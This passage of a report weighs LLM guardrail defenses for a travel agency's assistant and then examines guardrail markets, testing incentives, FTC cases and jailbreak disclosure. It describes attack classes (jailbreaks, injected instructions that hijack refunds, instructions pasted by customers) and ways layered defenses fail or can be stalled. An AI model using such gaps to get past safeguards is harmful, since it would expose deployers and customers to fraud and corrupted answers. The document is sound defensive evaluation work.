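### Changing the weights

The weights of 1, 10 and 3 are judgments, so the agency should check whether other reasonable weights lead to a different choice.

| Jailbreak weight | Action weight | Answer weight | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | A |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2.40 | 1.25 | 1.50 | B |
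| 1 | 10 | 3 | 4.80 | 2.50 | 1.50 | C |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4.80 | 2.50 | 3.00 | B |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 4.80 | 5.80 | 6.00 | A |

With these attack success rates, C has the lowest worst expected harm if a hijacked action is more than twice as harmful as a corrupted answer and more than 2.4 times as harmful as a jailbreak. A has the lowest if neither a hijacked action nor a corrupted answer is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as a jailbreak. B has the lowest in all other cases, though sometimes only because jailbreaks succeed 58% of the time against B and 60% against C. A test with a few hundred attacks per class couldn't establish such a small difference.

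The agency can therefore choose C without exact weights, as long as its managers agree that a fraudulent refund is at least three times as bad as either a misleading hotel recommendation or a jailbreak. A company whose assistant gives medical advice might consider a corrupted answer as bad as a hijacked action, and C would then be the wrong choice.

The same check works for the ASRs. With the original weights, C's rate for hijacked actions could rise from 1% to 15% without changing its worst expected harm, because corrupted answers would still cause at least as much expected harm. C would rank above B until that rate reached 25%.

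This margin is useful because researchers have rarely tested designs like C against attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools of this kind, tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of permissions. Under a standard attack, Progent cut the average ASR from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also lowered average task completion from 45% to 27%. An attack that disguised the harmful action as routine and already approved succeeded slightly less often, at 2.6%. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how Progent would perform against a stronger attacker, because they used a small model and one handwritten attack, and they suspect that the disguise also made the agent less likely to obey.

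### Using A and C together

A and C seem to complement each other, since A helps most where C does nothing. *A Survey on Agentic Security* concludes that no single layer is enough, partly because isolation doesn't stop attacks that work through the meaning of a text.

If A and C don't interfere with each other, their separate results suggest that together they would have ASRs of about 20% for jailbreaks, 1% for hijacked actions and 48% for corrupted answers. With the original weights, the worst expected harm would be 1.44, only slightly better than the 1.5 for C alone, because neither defense does much about corrupted answers. Adding A mainly protects against an error in the jailbreak weight. The worst expected harm starts to rise once that weight passes 2.5 for C alone, but not until it passes 7.2 for the pair. By the same reasoning, B and C together would have a worst expected harm of 0.9,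 so the agency should consider pairing C with B before settling on A.

These figures are all predictions, and similar predictions have been wrong. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards, no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger safeguard did alone. Their seven-layer stack also refused more harmless prompts than the layers' separate results implied. They tested an older model, so the effects may differ in size on the agency's assistant, but its safeguards could still interfere with each other.

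Yang found that text-matching rules and language-model judges were nearly independent, but the evidence is inconclusive. A planned statistical test could not establish independence, and no attacker in the study adapted to either layer. An attacker who knows both layers can search specifically for something that passes both.

A and C could interfere with each other in several ways:

- C may have the assistant write a plan or a short program, and A may mistake it for something harmful. The pair would then complete fewer than the roughly 72.6% of tasks that the separate costs imply.
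- A supplier's email could contain forbidden text, so that A blocks the assistant's summary of it. An attacker could use this to stop the assistant from working. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4o with the detector Prompt Guard 2 completed 60% of tasks without an attack and 21% under attack, because the detector threw away the whole document when it found an injection.
- A customer could unknowingly paste planted instructions into a request. C trusts the customer's own words, so the instructions could become part of its plan, and A may not flag them because they mention no forbidden topic.

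Only a joint test can show whether these problems occur. The team would need to attack the combined system directly, spend as much time on it as on each defense alone, and include pasted instructions as a fourth class of attack. It should use the same goals for the undefended assistant, A, C and the pair, and measure how many harmless tasks each completes. If the pair lets through many more than 20% of jailbreaks or finishes far fewer than 72% of tasks, the agency can't rely on the separate results.

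### The verdict

A fair summary for the agency's managers might read:

For an assistant that reads outside material and can issue refunds, C had the lowest worst-case expected harm of the three defenses in tests with equal attacker effort. This holds if a hijacked action does more than twice as much harm as a corrupted answer and more than 2.4 times as much as a jailbreak. C lowers task completion from 80% to 73%, so B may be the better choice if attacks are very rare. With C alone, 60% of jailbreaks and 50% of attempts to corrupt an answer still succeed. We have not tested any combination of defenses, instructions that customers paste into their requests, or tasks that the assistant can't plan in advance.

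## How comparisons influence which defenses are adopted

The travel agency could choose sensibly because one team had attacked all three defenses with equal effort. Most buyers don't have such a comparison. They can look up a guardrail's price, measure its delay in an afternoon and read its headline score, but they can't tell how well it would withstand a determined attacker. Vendors therefore have good reason to compete on the things buyers can check, and much less reason to spend money on robustness.

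### Are guardrails a market for lemons?

The economist George Akerlof described in 1970 how a market can fill up with bad products, and Ross Anderson applied the idea to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In Anderson's example, 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones ("lemons") are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will pay $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only lemons are on offer. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000.

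In the model, buyers can't judge quality, which is probably true of most guardrail customers. According to *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*, a 2026 article by the AI testing company Mindgard, many customers can't write realistic attacks and end up asking the vendor how to test its own product. But a large bank can hire a red team, and anyone can download an open filter and attack it. Buyers may not learn much from using a product either. Users complain about a mistaken refusal the same day, but a successful attack may leave no visible trace.

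Sellers may not know the quality of what they sell. The Financial Cryptography blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that security vendors are as ill-informed as their customers, and calls the result a "Market for Silver Bullets". Some of the evidence on AI defenses fits this argument, since developers have often tested their own work only against weak attacks and may sincerely believe the 99% figures they report. This matters for policy because a disclosure rule can only reveal weaknesses that vendors know about. If nobody has run a hard test, someone has to pay for one.

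The last step of Akerlof's argument, in which good products leave the market, applies least well to guardrails. A car owner can keep a good car rather than sell it for too little, but a software vendor has already paid for development and can supply another copy at almost no cost, so a strong guardrail can stay on sale at a low price. Quality is more likely to suffer earlier, when a vendor decides whether to fund six more months of red teaming that no customer will notice.

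### The pressure to beat a baseline

A paper on a new defense is easier to publish if the defense beats existing ones, called baselines. The researchers who propose the defense usually choose the attacks and run the baselines themselves. They understand their own method best and may tune it more carefully than the baselines without meaning to cheat.

Even a little tuning can make a new defense look convincingly better than an equally good baseline. Suppose both let through 20% of attacks, and the researchers have 100 test attacks. They try five versions of their own defense, all equally effective, and run the baseline once at its default settings. If the results vary independently, there is about an even chance that at least one version lets through 15% or less of the test attacks, and the researchers report that version. Testing it on fresh attacks would remove most of this advantage.

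Authors also decide what a defense may read during the test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail whose benefit was statistically significant in either three of four test conditions or none, depending only on which text filled one internal slot. The attack, prompts, defense and judge stayed the same. Testing with a stronger attacker wouldn't expose this problem, because the mistake is in what the test gives the defense.

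Commercial and academic incentives can also influence the same paper. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), employees of the security vendor Enkrypt AI compare their company's guardrail with products from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and others. Their main conclusion, that more security often means less usability, is reasonable and agrees with independent work. Their ranking of the products calls for more caution because their company sells one of them.

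Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the publication system is biased against defenses. An attack paper only has to break one version of one model, while reviewers expect a defense to work across many models and attackers without making the system less useful. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 research surveys and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. At security conferences and journals, attack papers outnumbered defense papers by about 2 to 1.

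These counts are weak evidence about reviewing standards, because they cover papers cited in surveys, not those that reviewers accepted or rejected. Defense papers also slightly outnumbered attack papers at three of the largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. But Zhang's point about attack papers is fair. Attack researchers can choose favorable conditions too, so a buyer who reads only attack papers may overestimate the danger.

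Later researchers often hold defenses to a strict standard that reviewers didn't apply. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks broke more than 50 defenses from leading machine learning conferences. The paper predicts fewer such corrections for language models, because attacking them takes more computing power and many researchers lack the resources or the incentive. Nasr and colleagues did retest 12 defenses later that year, but few university groups could match their resources, so a weak result may now go uncorrected for longer.

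### What is known about buyers

There is little direct evidence that misleading scores change which guardrails companies buy. Most of what exists concerns cybersecurity products in general.

The most detailed source is Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), for which Joseph Hubback interviewed more than 100 people, about half of them heads of security at large organizations. About 90% thought security technology doesn't work as well as it needs to. Only about 20% of the security heads brought up penetration testing (hiring people to attack a system) without being asked, while more than half mentioned advice from peers. One technology chief guessed that 80% of organizations don't really check whether a tool works, 19% look into it, and 1% test it fully. Others Hubback asked broadly agreed with this guess.

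Garrison Technology, a security company, paid for Hubback's time. eSecurity Planet's *Most Security Product Buyers Aren't Getting Promised Results* also reports that most buyers don't test, but its source is Hubback speaking on a panel, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Sophos, a security vendor, commissioned *The cybersecurity trust reality in 2026*, a survey of 5,000 IT and security decision-makers in which 79% said it was hard to assess how trustworthy a new provider is. The Cloud Security Alliance reports a 2026 survey in which 93% preferred security features built into a broader platform. If guardrail buyers have the same preference, many will take whatever their cloud provider includes, and a better score won't help a small vendor much. Similarly, Anderson observed that managers often buy from big names because doing so makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong.

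Sales advice gives some idea of what vendors think buyers want. *AI security beyond the model*, a guide from the AI security vendor F5, tells buyers to expect measurable accuracy "on known attack patterns", low delay and few false positives. It also sensibly tells them to ask about test methods and the limits of coverage. But a vendor could meet the accuracy criterion by testing on a static attack set. *AI Vendor Race* (Lee, 2026), published by the research firm Gartner, recommends guardrails to technology companies as a way to shorten the sales process by removing "friction for buyers". A company that buys a guardrail for this reason may care more about having one than about how well it works.

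An experiment offers better evidence that labels can change choices. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants completed tasks over ten rounds and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the lemons, even though it left out a second measure of quality. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, but it shrank when lemons dominated the market. The labels were correct and no attackers were involved, so the experiment didn't test whether misleading labels would steer buyers toward lemons just as effectively, though this is plausible.

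Researchers also keep using defenses as baselines after someone breaks them. Nasr and colleagues broke Prompt Guard and PIGuard in October 2025, but both appeared in new comparisons in 2026. This doesn't show that companies still choose them. Procurement records would be better evidence if they listed the guardrails a buyer considered, the scores it saw and its reasons for choosing one. Without such records, the claim that bad comparisons lead to bad purchases is a reasonable inference from how buyers behave in similar markets.

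### Lawsuits over antivirus tests

Antivirus companies and their testers have argued for decades over what counts as a fair test. In 2008, vendors and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) to agree on rules. Under its testing standard, testers announce a test and publish their plan in advance, and vendors can comment on the results.

A dispute between the security company CrowdStrike and the testing firm NSS Labs shows the problem these rules address. CrowdStrike sued in 2017 to stop NSS from publishing a test of its product, arguing in part that its license terms prohibited such tests. The court refused to block publication. When the two companies settled in 2019, NSS acknowledged that it hadn't configured the product properly and that its results were inaccurate. Keeping the test secret would have denied buyers an independent check, but the published test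 misled them. A test of a guardrail could easily mislead buyers in the same way if the tester ran it at the wrong threshold.

A standards body can also have its own interests. In 2018, NSS sued AMTSO and three vendors, alleging that they had conspired to keep products away from testers who didn't follow AMTSO's standard. NSS later dropped the case against AMTSO. An AI equivalent would face the same suspicion if the companies under test wrote the rules. Advance notice is also a problem for adaptive testing, because a vendor who knows the plan can prepare for it. Testers could keep most of the benefit of advance notice by letting the vendor check the configuration without revealing the attacks.

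### Accuracy claims and the FTC

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make deceptive claims about their products. One case involved Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from generative AI programs. The FTC alleged that the developers had trained the tool to classify only academic writing, and that independent tests found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, which is barely better than guessing if half the texts are AI-written.

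The final order, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates to August 28, 2025, requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim when it makes the claim, but doesn't set a minimum accuracy. Workado must also keep that evidence and, according to the FTC, file compliance reports for several years.

The second case was against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. These scanners are closer to guardrails because they have to detect threats among many harmless items. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. After a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife later used in a stabbing, school officials raised its sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv settled without admitting guilt.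 The settlement prohibits it from misrepresenting test results or false alarm rates and lets some schools cancel their contracts.

Evolv Technology (2025) reported that 60 of the 65 customers eligible to cancel under the settlement stayed. The settlement had excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or later bought additional ones, so the 65 didn't include the most committed customers.

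For *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman asked school officials why they kept Evolv's scanners. Some had tested the scanners with real weapons or had seen them find guns, and one said that Evolv had been open with him about their limits. (An investment fund affiliated with the publisher owned Evolv shares.) In Dorchester County, Maryland, the scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. About 23% of scans set off an alarm, and fewer than 1 in 250 alarms was for a weapon. An email from the county's records defended the system on the grounds that "Doing nothing was NOT an option."

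The schools could count the weapons their scanners found but not the ones they missed. Companies that use guardrails have the same problem with attacks, so they too might keep a product after regulators challenge its advertising. That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since a product that works less well than advertised may still be better than none.

Guardrail vendors could face FTC action over misleading claims even if they sell only to businesses. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 cases over misleading AI claims since 2024, and seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. Writing for the same firm in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*,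 Fleischaker (2026) thinks that scrutiny has intensified.

Deception cases like the one against Workado can stop broad claims that rest on narrow evidence. A vendor that tested a filter on one public list of attacks and advertised that the filter blocks 99% of all attacks would be in much the same position as Workado. Deception law can't replace better tests, however, because a vendor that named the list would probably be safe, even if the list was so old that buyers could learn almost nothing from the figure.

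### Who pays for the test?

Around two thirds of the people Hubback interviewed wanted independent assessments of security products. Anderson's history of government security certification suggests that who pays for an assessment matters. The US government did its own evaluations under an early scheme called the Orange Book and relied on the results. A later European scheme had vendors pay commercial evaluators, and the international Common Criteria kept that arrangement. This let vendors look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory, although disputed cases are likely to be worse than average.

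Buyers could pay instead. A telecommunications security chief told Hubback that each set of detailed tests costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. If 50 companies shared a $300,000 test, each would pay $6,000. But once they publish the results, everyone else gets them free, so each company has a reason to wait for others to pay. Governments and insurers can avoid this problem more easily, and Anderson notes that insurance laboratories already test equipment for their member companies.

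Independent testers also have something to sell. Mindgard warns in its article that vendors' claims amount to "marking your own homework" and compares them to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. It says it has never seen a guardrail that attackers couldn't bypass. Salivio (2026) reported in *Mindgard launches GuardBuster to test AI guardrails* that the company launched a guardrail-testing product that same June. Mindgard gains when buyers distrust guardrails, and the customers who come to it may already suspect a problem. It also doesn't name the products or report success rates and attacker effort, so its claim is no more useful for a comparison than a vendor's 99% figure. The warning may well be right, since Nasr and colleagues found much the same thing and published their methods.

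Nonprofit testers can have conflicts of interest too. FAR.AI tests models before release for many of the developers it might rank. This gives it valuable access, but also a reason to stay on good terms with them. Publishing the contracts and funding behind each test would help readers judge such conflicts.

### Purchasing rules and the right to publish

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments refuse to buy products that fail a basic test, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. This would give vendors a financial reason to fix known weaknesses, and buyers wouldn't need the expertise to find them. But companies might aim only to meet the minimum. A bank's security chief told Hubback that regulators are satisfied "if you buy the industry standard products". A purchasing rule would work better if the test used regularly updated attacks and set a limit on false refusals.

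Contracts can also protect buyers' right to test. Some software licenses forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's permission. In 2003, a New York court stopped Network Associates, which then made McAfee antivirus software, from using such a clause. Guardrail buyers could ask for explicit permission to attack the product and to publish the results once the vendor has had time to check the configuration and fix serious flaws. Nasr and colleagues urge developers to make defenses easy for people to query, but this is of little use if the license forbids testing.

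Jailbreaks are harder to disclose safely because publishing all the details can help criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that current rules keep far more secret than safety requires. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for certain jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons, but require participants to sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

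These rules distort comparisons between companies. If researchers find ten serious jailbreaks in one model under a nondisclosure agreement and publish two in another, the second model looks worse. Developers also grade the severity of reports about their own models, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to grade low.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their grading criteria and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a waiting period. Eventually, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, notify every affected company and publish statistics on the frequency, severity and repair time of jailbreaks. A center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws since 1988. Anthropic already runs a more open program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, with no nondisclosure agreement.

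Even a clearinghouse couldn't rank models fairly by counting reports. A popular model with generous rewards would attract more researchers and probably more reports than an obscure one, so a count would penalize the company that invited scrutiny. Comparing repair times for flaws of similar severity would be fairer.

### When a weak filter is worth having

Demanding tests could do harm if they lead buyers to conclude that no defense works and install none. Suppose a chatbot with no filter faces 900 casual jailbreak attempts copied from the internet and 100 attempts by persistent attackers each month, and all of them succeed. A weak filter stops 80% of the casual attempts and 5% of the persistent attackers' attempts. Successful jailbreaks fall from 1,000 to 275, which is a good result for a filter that costs little and rarely blocks honest users. A buyer who saw only that persistent attackers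 succeed 95% of the time might have turned it down.

The same filter helps less if the persistent attackers do most of the damage. If each of their successes is 100 times as harmful as a casual attacker's, the filter reduces total harm by only about 11%. That may still justify the price, but the filter becomes a bad purchase if the company trusts it enough to give the chatbot access to customer accounts that it would otherwise have withheld.

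There is some indirect evidence that pessimism affects buyers. Hubback found that many company leaders assume they will get hacked whatever they do, which weakens their demand for better products. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, people underused good systems even when the labels gave complete information, handing over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The Evolv customers, by contrast, kept a product despite bad publicity. None of this shows how guardrail buyers react to adaptive tests, but researchers could survey them directly.

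Mindgard itself calls guardrails a valuable layer of defense, and few critics recommend removing them. Vendors and testers could reduce the risk of overreaction by reporting results for casual and persistent attackers side by side.
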